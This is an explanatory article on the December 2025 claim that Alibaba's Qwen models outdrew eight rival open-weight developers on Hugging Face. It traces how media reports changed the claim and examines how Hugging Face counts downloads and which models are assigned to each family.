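# The December 2025 Hugging Face download rankings of open-weight model families

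## Hugging Face, open-weight models and the December 2025 claim

In December 2025 Alibaba's Qwen models had more downloads on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing AI models, than the models of Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and MiniMax combined. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open language models and their adoption, puts the totals at 87.5 million for Qwen and 61.3 million for the other eight developers together. MEXC reported the comparison on 12 January 2026 in *Qwen tops global AI rankings with 700 million users* (2026), crediting it to the consultancy AIBase. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported it the next day in *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026).

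The comparison covers only Hugging Face downloads in December 2025, and only models that their developers have published there for anyone to download. It therefore excludes ChatGPT but includes two models that OpenAI published in August 2025.

### Open-weight and closed models

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict, piece by piece, how a text continues. During training, a computer processes an enormous quantity of text and, after each batch, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. The finished model is a set of files, so anyone who has those files has the model.

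An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People can use it without going through the developer, keep the same version for as long as they like, and train it further on their own data (fine-tuning). A closed model stays on its owner's servers. Customers use it through an app or an API (a connection between programs), and the company sets the price and decides when to withdraw a version. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives OpenAI and Anthropic as the American examples of closed development.

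Companies often release the weights of some models and withhold those of others. OpenAI has released a few models' weights and withheld most. Williams (2025) notes in *The best Chinese open-weight models*, a guide from December 2025, that Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in late 2025.

Not everyone who uses an open model downloads it. Anybody with the weights and enough hardware can sell access to the model as a service, and many companies do. According to Williams, Zixuan Li, product director at Zhipu AI, estimated that his company accounts for perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of all the services connected with its GLM models. Li said a Chinese start-up would accept this because some companies that will not try a Chinese model over the developer's API may try one they can run themselves.

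News reports, including Xinhua's, tend to call all of these models "open-source". Strictly, that is a higher standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, asks for information about the training data as well as the weights. Mozilla, in *The state of open source AI* (2026), found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied this information. In Williams's guide, only Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI release more than the weights. The Allen Institute, an American non-profit, published the training code and data for its Olmo 3 models. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, according to Longpre, Akiki, Lund and colleagues (2025) in *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

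The distinction does not affect the December comparison. Lambert and Brand include models with weights on Hugging Face regardless of their licence or how little their developers disclose, so "open-weight" is the accurate term.

### Parameters, sizes and families

The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. "B" stands for a billion, so Qwen3-0.6B has 600 million parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The number matters because a computer normally has to hold all the parameters in memory while the model runs. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, Qwen3-0.6B needs about 1.2 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. Kimi K2 Thinking, a version from November 2025, is a download of more than 600 gigabytes, even with its parameters compressed to little more than half a byte each. Williams mentions one enthusiast who ran a further compressed copy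 on a personal computer, where it produced half a token per second. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called "mixture of experts". DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. This saves computation, but the other parameters still have to be held in memory. Some model names include both numbers. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Lambert and Brand use the total when they sort models by size.

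Within one generation, a larger model is usually more capable but slower and more expensive to run, so a single developer may release a dozen sizes. Much of the work that companies give to language models is simple and repetitive. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open-source AI, describes models with a few hundred million parameters being used for search, tagging and document processing, and models with a few billion being used for coding, reasoning and tasks that mix text with images. Fine-tuning a small model for a particular job often closes much of the gap with a large one. A developer that releases only large models leaves the users of smaller ones to other developers.

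A model family means all the models that one developer has released under its name, across versions and sizes. Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 all belong to Meta's family. Families can be very large because developers release models of different sizes in several variants: a base model, an "Instruct" version with extra training in following requests, a "VL" version that also takes in images, a "Coder" version for programming, and compressed editions of several of these. Lambert and Brand list 66 models in the Qwen3 generation alone.

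### The Hugging Face Hub

Hugging Face began in 2016 as a chatbot company, according to *Hugging Face is growing fast* in The Decoder. Longpre and colleagues judge that its website, the Hub, has been the primary place for sharing open-weight models since 2019.

The Hub is a collection of repositories, which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes as folders that keep a history of every change to their contents. A model's repository holds its parameters and the smaller files needed to run it. Other repositories hold datasets or small applications, called "Spaces", that let visitors try a model in the browser. Visitors can download a model's files by hand or write code that gives the repository's name to a software library, such as Hugging Face's Transformers, which downloads them automatically.

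Hugging Face reported that it had 13 million users in 2025 and hosted more than 2 million public models and more than half a million datasets. More than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts. Start-ups use open models as standard components of their products. Many individuals also compress or adapt a large developer's model and upload the result under their own names.

Growth has not slowed since. *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives*, from theCUBE Research, reports that the number of public models rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. In *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported more than 3 million at the start of December. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories.

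Very few of these models have much effect on a download ranking. In the spring of 2026 the 200 most popular models, one in ten thousand, accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads on the site. According to a summer report from Hugging Face, summarised by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A developer with a few very popular models can therefore get more downloads than one with hundreds of ordinary releases, so the number of models in a family does not by itself explain its total.

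The Hub has competitors, including ModelScope, which Alibaba runs and where it also publishes Qwen. The December comparison does not include downloads from ModelScope.

### Qwen and the eight other developers

Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing company based in Hangzhou. It released its first open Qwen model in 2023 and, according to Xinhua, was the first major Chinese technology company to publicly release its own language model. By January 2026 it had published nearly 400 open Qwen models, covering 119 languages and dialects, and Rai reported that the number had passed 460 by August. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026, after the December 2025 count. In early December 2026, Qwen4 models were appearing on Qwen's Hub page.

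The Qwen family stands out for its breadth. In *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), Hugging Face describes it as a range of models of different sizes and functions from which other developers take parts, with no single flagship. Williams found a very good Qwen model at practically every size up to 235 billion parameters. He also spoke to several people whose organisations could not use any Chinese models, including Qwen, because of branding or compliance.

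The table gives the eight developers on the other side of the comparison, with their best-known open models at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Country | Best-known open models | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | Llama 3.1, Llama 4 | Owner of Facebook; Llama was the most prominent open family until early 2025 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | Subsidiary of the hedge fund High-Flyer |
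| OpenAI | United States | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | Maker of ChatGPT; most of its models are closed |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | Start-up; early leader in open models, in late 2023 |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron | Chip maker |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | China | GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 | Start-up, active since 2019 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K2 | Start-up, active since 2023 |
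| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M2 | Start-up; favoured closed models before 2025 |

Four of the eight developers whose downloads Qwen exceeded are Chinese, three are American and one is French, so the comparison is not one between China and the United States. Rai does describe download counts as one measure of influence in the AI race between the two countries, and Chinese developers had changed the field during 2025. In January, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company's app briefly overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store, Nvidia's shares lost almost a fifth of their value within days, and a string of Chinese companies began to publish their own model weights.

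The eight also differ greatly in what they offer. OpenAI's entry consists of two models. Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu concentrate their new releases on large models, which few people can run at home, whereas Meta and Mistral had been publishing small and medium-sized ones for years. Several of the eight have released new models since the December downloads. 凤凰网 lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B among the releases that drew attention in 2026.

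The claim's meaning depends on what the Hub counts as a download, since both people and programs fetch files. It also depends on which models went into Qwen's total, because Alibaba has published hundreds and other people have uploaded far more copies and adaptations. The choice of the eight rivals matters too, since it leaves out Google and Microsoft, which also publish open models. Finally, the meaning depends on how closely downloads follow use, since one person can download a model and never run it while another downloads it once and serves it to thousands of customers.

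## How the claim was made and reported

The December comparison most probably began with Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report* and writes the newsletter Interconnects. The newsletter's *8 plots that explain the state of open models* is a set of charts based on download counts for 1,152 language models. In one chart, Lambert compared a handful of Qwen3 models with all the models from six of the eight rivals. In the next, he compared all of Qwen's language models with those from all eight rivals, adding DeepSeek and Meta, and Qwen still came out ahead for December.

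Lambert wrote the post at the start of 2026. It opens with "Starting 2026" and includes counts for all of December. He looks forward to Qwen 4 but doesn't mention Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in February.

### From AIBase to Xinhua

Lahiri (2026) reports in *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm* that AIBase published the comparison on Friday 9 January and cited "Hugging Face data" for it. An X account called Sino_Market posted the claim the same day at 07:37 UTC, mid-afternoon in China, according to the time encoded in the post's identification number. A contributor to *Alibaba and other Chinese tech*, a thread on the investors' forum Inderes, shared the post.

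The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported on the AIBase item on Monday 12 January. Lahiri's article, which cites the newspaper, came out the same day, as did a version on the cryptocurrency news site Cryptopolitan that other sites then copied. Xinhua followed on Tuesday, and the Hangzhou city government put Xinhua's text on its website.

Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, according to Cryptopolitan's *Qwen becomes world's most downloaded AI system with 700 million users* (2026), so the newspaper helped spread a flattering claim about its owner to an international audience. The ownership is a reason to look for the original count, though it does not make the count wrong.

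Lahiri and Cryptopolitan both call AIBase a consultancy, but the product directories Peerlist and Firsto describe something closer to an AI news site, with tutorials and listings of new products. In the one passage that both articles quote, AIBase celebrates "tens of thousands of real-world applications" built on Qwen and a "historic peak" for Chinese open models, but gives no download figures.

### Whether AIBase made its own count

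AIBase probably repeated Lambert's result. This inference rests mainly on the list of rivals, since none of the articles by Lahiri, Cryptopolitan and Xinhua mentions Lambert.

The developers named are better evidence of a link between the two comparisons than the shared month, since anyone writing in early January would have used December, the latest full month. The two articles that credit AIBase name five developers, all on Lambert's list. Xinhua names the same eight as Lambert, and lists the last six in the same order as his post: OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu AI (his "Z.ai"), Moonshot and MiniMax.

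Lambert's chart and Xinhua's list both omit Google. This shared omission is much less likely to be a coincidence than a matching order would be. Hugging Face later counted nearly twice as many downloads for Google's models as for Meta's in the first seven months of 2026, so a fresh count of Qwen's most popular rivals should have included Google.

The credit to "Hugging Face data" is consistent with this explanation, because Lambert's raw numbers also come from Hugging Face. The site shows download counts for individual models, and Lambert and Brand record them every day to obtain trends that the site does not display. Comparing a month's downloads for whole families requires this work, and nothing in the descriptions of AIBase suggests that it does it.

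The inference has two weak points. It requires Lambert's post to have appeared by 9 January, but the text of the post shows only the month in which he wrote it. The comparison may also have reached AIBase through Alibaba, whose Qwen team gave Xinhua several other figures, including Qwen's total downloads and number of derivatives.

If the inference is right, the January articles all rest on one count, and the number of outlets that carried it does not make it more reliable. Lambert made that count, not Alibaba, but a large Chinese lead also helps the case he is making. He uses the data to support the ATOM Project, a campaign for investment in open models that he started in August 2025 after a run of strong Chinese releases.

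### Changes in the wording

Lambert wrote that Qwen's downloads exceeded those of "literally every other organization we're tracking" combined, which limits the claim to the developers on his list. Lahiri made a different and stronger claim by calling the rivals "the following eight most popular models on the platform". Meta, Mistral and the others are developers, not single models, and no one had shown that these eight were the most popular on Hugging Face. Cryptopolitan and Xinhua similarly referred to "the next eight".

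Lahiri kept one useful qualification, describing the December downloads as "estimated", which suits a figure worked out from repeated readings of a public counter. Neither Cryptopolitan nor Xinhua used the word. Xinhua also did not mention AIBase and attributed the comparison to "Data from Hugging Face", which makes it look like a ranking that Hugging Face had published.

A post on the Inderes forum referred to "the next seven competitors" instead of eight. This may be a slip by the contributor or by the X account. The X post dates from the Friday on which AIBase published, so the details began to change early.

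The most misleading change was to the total of 700 million downloads that accompanied the comparison. Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Overtakes Western Rivals In Global AI Adoption* called the downloads "700 Million Installs". Cryptopolitan's headline changed them to "700 million users", and the copy on MEXC has a new headline that still refers to users, although its text correctly refers to downloads. A reader could easily take the headline to be about Alibaba's consumer chatbot app, which is also called Qwen. TechBriefly's *Alibaba's Qwen 3 surpasses 600 million downloads* (2025) reports that the app had 30 million monthly active users in early December, less than a twentieth of the headline figure.

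### The total of 700 million

Xinhua credited the 700 million figure to the Qwen team, so it came from Alibaba. Lambert and Brand's counts allow a rough check.

A later count put Qwen's cumulative downloads at 942.1 million by March 2026, including 153.6 million in February. If the March total runs to the end of February, Qwen had 788.5 million downloads by the end of January. A total of 700 million at New Year would then imply about 88 million downloads in January, close to December's 87.5 million.

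Working forwards from the autumn gives a slightly lower total. Qwen had 325.4 million downloads when it overtook Llama in September 2025. If that was the total on 1 September, and no autumn month had more downloads than December, Qwen would have had at most about 675 million at New Year. But the Qwen team spoke in the second week of January, and at nearly 3 million downloads a day the total would have reached 700 million by about the 9th.

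It is unclear what date the March total runs to. Lambert and Brand explain that their monthly labels refer to the first of the month, so "March" should mean everything up to 28 February. But in a caption about smaller American developers, they give the date 27 March and compare those developers' downloads with Qwen's 942.1 million. If Qwen's total also runs to 27 March, most of that month's downloads must also be subtracted. At February's daily rate, that is about 148 million, which lowers the New Year total to roughly 550 million.

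In that case the Qwen team's figure would be far too high for the models that Lambert and Brand track. It could still be correct for a wider set, since the two leave out image generators and some other types. The earlier cut-off is more likely, because it follows their stated rule and the date in the caption may apply only to the American developers. So 700 million is plausible, but the check could be off by 150 million.

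TechBriefly reported 600 million downloads on 15 December, which fits a total of 700 million in the second week of January. But it attributed them to Qwen3 alone, which cannot be right if the whole Qwen family, including the very popular Qwen2.5 models, reached 700 million only a few weeks later.

### Alibaba's shares

Alibaba's shares rose more than 5 per cent in Hong Kong on 12 January, according to Cryptopolitan, and Lahiri reported that they were up 4.41 per cent in New York before the market opened.

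It is impossible to say how much of this was due to the download figures, and investors had other reasons to buy. They had heard that China might soon allow limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Alibaba could use for its AI services. Lahiri reports that this news had already lifted the shares by more than 5 per cent on Thursday 8 January, the day before AIBase published, although they lost some of the gain early on Friday. Alibaba had also recently formed a division for its consumer AI products. The shares had risen by more than 87 per cent in twelve months, so a day of gains was not unusual.

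### Alibaba's figures of August 2026

Seven months later, Alibaba announced much larger numbers in an emailed statement, which Rai reported on 15 August. This time, Hugging Face had published its own numbers, in its 14 August report on open models.

| | Alibaba | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen downloads | More than 3 billion | 2,045 million |
| Period | All time, or six months (accounts differ) | January to July 2026 |
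| Platforms | All, including ModelScope | Hugging Face only |
| Qwen derivatives | More than 300,000 | 151,448 |

The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* treated the difference between Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads and Hugging Face's 2,045 million as an exaggeration by Alibaba. It described Alibaba's figure as "about a third larger", but it is 47 per cent larger. More importantly, the two figures cover different platforms and probably different periods.

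Rai wrote in Bloomberg that Qwen had accumulated its 3 billion downloads "in the past six months". China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) and eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) instead describe the figure as a cumulative total across all platforms, although eWeek took it from Rai's report.

The earlier total suggests that "cumulative" is correct. Adding Hugging Face's 2,045 million downloads for January to July to the 700 million that Qwen had around New Year gives about 2.75 billion. Downloads in the first half of August and on other platforms could easily account for the remaining 250 million or so. If Qwen had received 3 billion downloads in six months, around a billion would have had to come from outside Hugging Face. Its all-time total would also have been well above 3 billion, and Alibaba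 would have had good reason to announce that figure.

This sum is only approximate, because it combines a figure from the Qwen team with one from Hugging Face, and the two figures may not cover the same models. Lambert and Brand's counts imply about 240 million Qwen downloads for January and February together. To reach Hugging Face's total, Qwen would have needed about 360 million a month from March to July, more than twice its February figure. Downloads may have grown that fast, or Hugging Face may have included models that Lambert and Brand do not track.

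Qwen came first regardless. Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta over the same seven months, so Qwen had nearly five times as many as Google and nine times as many as Meta. Xinhua had already reported in January that Qwen overtook Llama in cumulative downloads by October 2025, although China Daily presented Qwen's lead over Meta as news.

The difference in derivatives is harder to explain. Alibaba claimed more than 180,000 in January and more than 300,000 in August, an increase of about 120,000. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as finding roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026, or about 40,000 in total, which implies that the Hub had around 110,000 at the start of the year. Hugging Face's August count was therefore below the number Alibaba had claimed in January. Derivatives on ModelScope and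 other sites may account for the difference, but Rai, China Daily and eWeek don't break down Alibaba's figure by platform.

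## What Hugging Face counts as a download

The December totals count web requests to Hugging Face's servers for certain files in each model's repository. A request counts even if the program that sent it never fetches the parameters or runs the model, and even if it sent the same request an hour earlier.

### Query files

Developers usually split a large model's parameters across many files, and some also publish the same parameters in a second format. If the Hub counted every file, fetching a model split into 100 files would add 100 downloads, compared with one for a small model stored in a single file.

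To avoid this, the Hub counts requests only for certain "query files", according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. The usual one is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's design, such as its number of layers. Most software needs this file before it can use the parameters, so a request for it is a reasonable sign that someone is loading the model. The 100 parameter files then add nothing to the count.

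Hugging Face counts both GET and HEAD requests as downloads. A GET request retrieves a file, while a HEAD request retrieves only information about it, such as its size and version.

The makers of a software library can replace the default with their own rule. For Nvidia's NeMo library, the Hub counts requests for files ending in ".nemo". A repository's tags can therefore affect which files count, and a wrong tag can leave real downloads uncounted. In the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, an uploader reports that two models stayed at zero for months, although the loading script fetched a config.json file from both. The count appeared once the uploader removed the tag "colpali". Another thread, *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, describes a model whose downloads did not register. The Hub did count requests for a dummy config.yaml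 file that the model didn't use.

The Hub treats GGUF files differently, counting every one that a user requests. GGUF is a common format for quantised copies of models, which are compressed to run on weaker hardware. A GGUF file normally contains a whole model, and a repository may offer several files with different degrees of compression. Hugging Face acknowledges that counting every file overcounts anyone who copies the entire repository, but expects most people to take only one.

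The query-file rule also applies to Lambert and Brand's figures, because they take their totals from Hugging Face's counter and refer readers to its documentation. They describe a download more loosely, as any web request to the address that hosts a model's files, which taken literally would include all 100 parameter files. Hugging Face had published the query-file rule by October 2024 and forum users were still citing it in June 2026, so it almost certainly applied in December 2025.

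### Loading a model already on the machine

A program that downloads a model through Hugging Face's software keeps a copy on the machine, in a folder called the cache. Hugging Face's documentation and code show that later uses of that copy can still add to the download count, although a contributor to the thread about the "colpali" tag says they don't.

By default, the software checks whether the developer has changed the model since it was cached. It sends a request to the Hub even when the latest version of a file is already in the cache, according to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, a guide to the software's settings. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows that this is a HEAD request. If the server's response matches the cached file, the software uses that file without fetching it again.

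When a script uses the Transformers library to load a copy of Qwen3-0.6B already on disk, the library first sends a HEAD request for config.json, the file that the Hub counts. The response identifies the exact version of the repository. Transformers then uses that identifier to find the other files on disk without sending a request for each one, as the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains. Loading the stored model therefore sends one counted request but transfers none of its 1.2 gigabytes of parameters.

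An older exchange supports this reading. The uploader of a private model asked why it had 11 downloads when nobody had used it (jodiak, in *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*). A Hugging Face employee replied that loading a model with Transformers' standard command increased its download count, and that the company's service for trying out models used that command in the background. He offered to see whether the company could exclude those loads.

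Some users avoid the repeat request by switching on offline mode, which stops all contact with the Hub, or by specifying the exact version they want, which lets the software go straight to the stored file. Companies running a model for customers have good reason to do one or the other, since they don't want a change or failure on the Hub to affect their service. A carefully run commercial service may therefore be counted only once, even though a casual script with the default settings is counted every time it starts.

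A first download may count twice. The code sends a HEAD request for config.json and then a GET request to fetch it, and Hugging Face's rule is to count every request to a query file. Hugging Face does not document whether the Hub counts the two requests as one.

### What different users add to the count

The cases in the table are invented, and they treat a HEAD request followed by a GET request as one download.

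| Illustrative case | People served | Downloads counted |
|---|---|---|
| An automated software test loads a small model 200 times a day for 30 days | A few programmers | 6,000 |
| A student starts a stored model once a day for 30 days, with default settings | 1 | 30 |
| A hobbyist tries three GGUF files of the same model to see which runs best | 1 | 3 |
| A hobbyist copies a whole repository containing 20 GGUF files | 1 | 20 |
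| A company copies a large model to its own servers once and runs it from there | 1,000,000 | 1 |

Automated tests like the first one are routine in software development. Whenever a programmer changes code, a server reruns the program to check that nothing has broken, and if the program uses a language model, the test may load one. The server often starts with an empty disk and downloads the model again. If it has kept a copy, it sends a HEAD request instead, which Hugging Face also counts as a download.

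Qwen's lead over the eight in December was 26.2 million downloads, as many as about 4,400 such tests would produce in a month. A few thousand programs that download often can therefore affect the ranking as much as millions of people. This doesn't show that tests produced the lead, and nobody has published a count of them.

Lambert and Brand say that automated tests, bots and repeated fetching inflate the totals, particularly for small models. They add that a new model design may attract extra test downloads, because programmers can use its smallest model to check that their software works with the others. They also recognise that the totals can understate use, since a large deployment may count as one download and cloud companies may keep their own copies of popular models.

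### Thirty days, all time and a calendar month

The Hub provides two download counts for each model, one for the last 30 days and one for the whole time since the model was created. Programs that request statistics get the 30-day count by default and have to ask for the all-time count specifically.

The 30-day download count is easy to confuse with the all-time total. In *Model download statistics* (2025), an academic who was collecting daily figures asked why the "total" for OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper small had fallen overnight. Another user pointed out that it was probably the 30-day count. Each day, that count adds the latest day's downloads and drops those from the oldest day in the window. If a model had 50,000 downloads on the oldest day and 40,000 on the latest, its count falls by 10,000, even though people are still downloading it.

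Neither number is the download total for December. The 30-day counter comes close on 1 January, but it leaves out one of December's 31 days. At Qwen's average of 2.8 million downloads a day, that would lower its total from 87.5 million to about 84.7 million.

Lambert and Brand get the monthly figure by subtraction, from their daily records of the all-time numbers. For December, the calculation is:

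December downloads = all-time total at the end of 31 December − all-time total at the end of 30 November

A family's total is the sum of the results for all its models. This works for any period, as long as someone saved the earlier number and the all-time counter goes up only because of new downloads.

### All-time counters that went down

The second condition failed in June 2026. A programmer tracking popular models reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that their all-time download totals were falling.

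| Model | 8 June 2026 | 13 June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

The models were still available under the same names. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue and that the team was working on it, but did not give a cause. Another contributor listed possible causes, including a bug, the removal of bot requests and a correction to old data.

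The real loss was larger than these figures show, because new downloads were still coming in. Qwen3.5-4B had averaged at least 150,000 downloads a day since its release. If that rate continued, it gained about 0.8 million over the five days, so the counter must have lost about 2.5 million earlier downloads for the total to fall by 1.7 million.

Subtracting the older total from the newer one therefore gives new downloads minus any removed from the older total, and it counts the whole loss in the month the counter changed. If a model gains 5 million downloads in June and its total is also revised down by 2 million, it appears to have had 3 million that month, even if all the removed downloads dated from April. Daily records show drops as large as those in June, but not drops smaller than the same day's new downloads.

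A small revision to an all-time total can also be large compared with a single month's downloads. If Qwen had 550 to 700 million downloads at New Year, a 4 per cent revision would have changed its December figure by 22 to 28 million, roughly its whole lead over the eight.

There is no sign that this happened in December 2025. The contributor who collected earlier complaints for the June thread thought the June case might be the first clear one of an all-time counter falling. A downward revision would have made Qwen's December figure too low. A revision could have created a false lead only if Hugging Face had added old downloads to Qwen's counters during the month without doing much the same for its rivals. A single correction in December could not explain why Qwen's lead was even wider in February 2026.

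Delayed updates are a more ordinary problem. The same contributor found that Hugging Face had confirmed a bug in June 2025 that affected updates to both counters. If the counters stopped for the last three days of one month and caught up in the next, then at December's rate about 8 million Qwen downloads would be counted in the later month. Rivals' downloads would shift too, so the comparison would change little.

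Changes to Hugging Face's software can also affect later counts. In July 2026 the company released a version that stores the list of files in a repository (Hugging Face's *pypi huggingface-hub 1.22.0*). When a program requests a complete repository it has already stored, it now makes one call to identify the current version instead of checking every file. If that call does not request a query file, the repeat no longer counts. This change came too late to affect December, but it could slightly lower the counts for later months even if people use the models in the same way.

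### Requests and people

Hugging Face does not deduplicate downloads by user, according to its *Publisher Analytics*, which describes a paid service for organisations that publish on the Hub. Subscribers can see daily downloads for each of their repositories. To estimate how many different users made those downloads, they need an add-on that provides a log of individual requests. Each log entry gives a scrambled user or network identifier, the software that sent the request and whether it was a GET or HEAD request.

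Alibaba could use those logs to work out what share of Qwen's downloads were HEAD requests and how many came from the same sources. It could not do the same for Meta or DeepSeek, because the logs cover only a publisher's own models. Only Hugging Face could compare unique downloaders for all nine developers, and it has not published such a comparison.

Even the logs would give only an estimate. A rented server may get a new network address every time it starts, so one program can look like hundreds of users. Conversely, everyone in an office may share an address. *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a note for researchers by yjernite on Hugging Face's site, gives changing addresses as one reason there is no "true download count".

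For datasets, Hugging Face counts everything that one network address fetches from a dataset within five minutes as a single download. The same rule for models would count the hobbyist who copies 20 GGUF files at once as one download, if the transfer is quick enough. It would do little to reduce the count from the automated test, because 200 loads spread evenly over a day are more than seven minutes apart.

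There are too many downloads for each one to represent a different person. Qwen's December total alone is almost seven downloads for each of Hugging Face's 13 million users. Many people download models without an account, but most of the difference more likely comes from programs that load the same models repeatedly.

### Which errors could change the ranking

Hugging Face's *HF Data for Research* recommends download counts for studying trends and for comparing models with one another, but warns that they are less reliable for "fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons". The December result does not depend on a fine distinction, because Qwen's total was 43 per cent higher than the eight's combined total, but the exact totals are less reliable than the order.

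Errors that raise or lower every developer's count by the same proportion do not change the ranking. For example, if the Hub counts each first download twice, and first downloads make up a similar share of each of the nine developers' downloads, all their totals are too high but Qwen is still ahead.

Repeated requests are more likely to favour Qwen, which publishes many small models of the kind that programmers use in tests. Undercounting large deployments disadvantages DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, whose large models often run on other companies' servers. The GGUF rule helps developers that publish their own GGUF files, although these count towards the December totals only if they are in repositories that Lambert and Brand track. Hugging Face's count also omits downloads from Alibaba's ModelScope, which lowers the totals of developers whose models are downloaded there.

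A simple calculation shows how uneven the repeats would have to be. Let q be the share of Qwen's December downloads that were repeats, and r the share for the eight rivals. With the repeats removed, Qwen stays ahead as long as:

87.5 × (1 − q) > 61.3 × (1 − r)

If none of the rivals' downloads were repeats, Qwen would lose its lead once 30 per cent of its own were. But the rivals' models are also used in tests and everyday scripts. If half of their downloads were repeats, 65 per cent of Qwen's would have to be repeats for it to lose its lead. Such a difference is possible because Qwen offers much more to people who want small models, but no public figures exist for either share.

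All of this could have happened without anyone manipulating the count. Lambert and Brand attribute the excess to automated tests, bots and repeated fetching, and do not accuse any developer of inflating its numbers. Hugging Face's documentation and the forum threads contain no evidence of deliberate inflation by Alibaba or any of the eight. Hugging Face described the falling counters of June 2026 as a known issue on its own side, and DeepSeek's fell by the largest percentage of the three, so the falls are not evidence of deliberate inflation.

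## Which models count towards a family

Qwen's December total of 87.5 million is the sum of downloads for every Qwen model on a list that Lambert and Brand maintain. Any family total requires such a list, because the Hub counts downloads for each repository separately and other people's copies of a model are often in separate repositories. Two people can therefore get very different totals for Qwen from the same download counts, depending on which repositories they include.

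### The list of tracked models

Lambert and Brand aim to include every prominent open language model released since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. To qualify, a model must take in text, alone or with other material such as images, and produce text. This excludes image generators, classifiers (such as those that flag harmful messages) and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that programs can search for texts with similar meanings. They exclude these because, in their view, small specialised models can dominate download counts while having very little effect on technical progress.

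Deciding which models are "prominent" takes judgement, but the list is public, so others can check it. It grew from 1,152 models in January 2026 to about 1,500 in the spring, and Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* refers to a "core few thousand" language models. Lambert and Brand's daily records cover all public models, so they can add a model late and still know how many downloads it had in December. The 87.5 million figure in their paper may therefore cover more models than Lambert's January chart, although Qwen was ahead of the eight in both.

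The list appears to include only models that developers published themselves. The paper ranks the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size groups, and none of the 70 is a copy from someone else's account. A copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct published by the start-up Gensyn is missing, although its 29.4 million downloads by late October 2025 would have put it at least fourth among models under 1B in May 2026. Compressed versions from the developer do count, and one of Qwen3-235B is in the top ten for its size.

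Lambert and Brand have a separate rule for derivatives, which they count to see whose models people adapt. A derivative must name a tracked model as its base, have more than five downloads, and be more than a conversion to GGUF or to MLX, a format for Apple computers. The download minimum removes uploads that hardly anyone has tried. It doesn't affect the December totals, which exclude downloads of other people's derivatives.

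The 2022 cut-off affects the eight rivals more than Qwen, whose first open model dates from 2023. It excludes OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and Meta's OPT-125M, from May 2022. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that few people use OPT-125M, but that it is downloaded by the automated tests of vLLM, a popular program for running models. Including such models would bring the eight closer to Qwen, but mostly by adding downloads that are poor evidence of use.

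### Older data and abnormal days

Hugging Face gave Lambert and Brand its download records for Meta, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. The rest of their download history comes from their own daily records. The older numbers contained large jumps that they could not explain, so they removed outliers with a test based on the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the values.

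Suppose that a model had these daily downloads in one week, in thousands and sorted from lowest to highest:

90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 120, 900

By a common convention, the lower quartile is the second number, 95, and the upper quartile is the sixth, 120. The interquartile range is the difference, 25. Lambert and Brand multiply the range by 2.5, which gives 62.5 here. In the usual form of the test, a day is abnormal if it falls more than that distance below the lower quartile or above the upper one:

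Lower limit = 95 − 62.5 = 32.5

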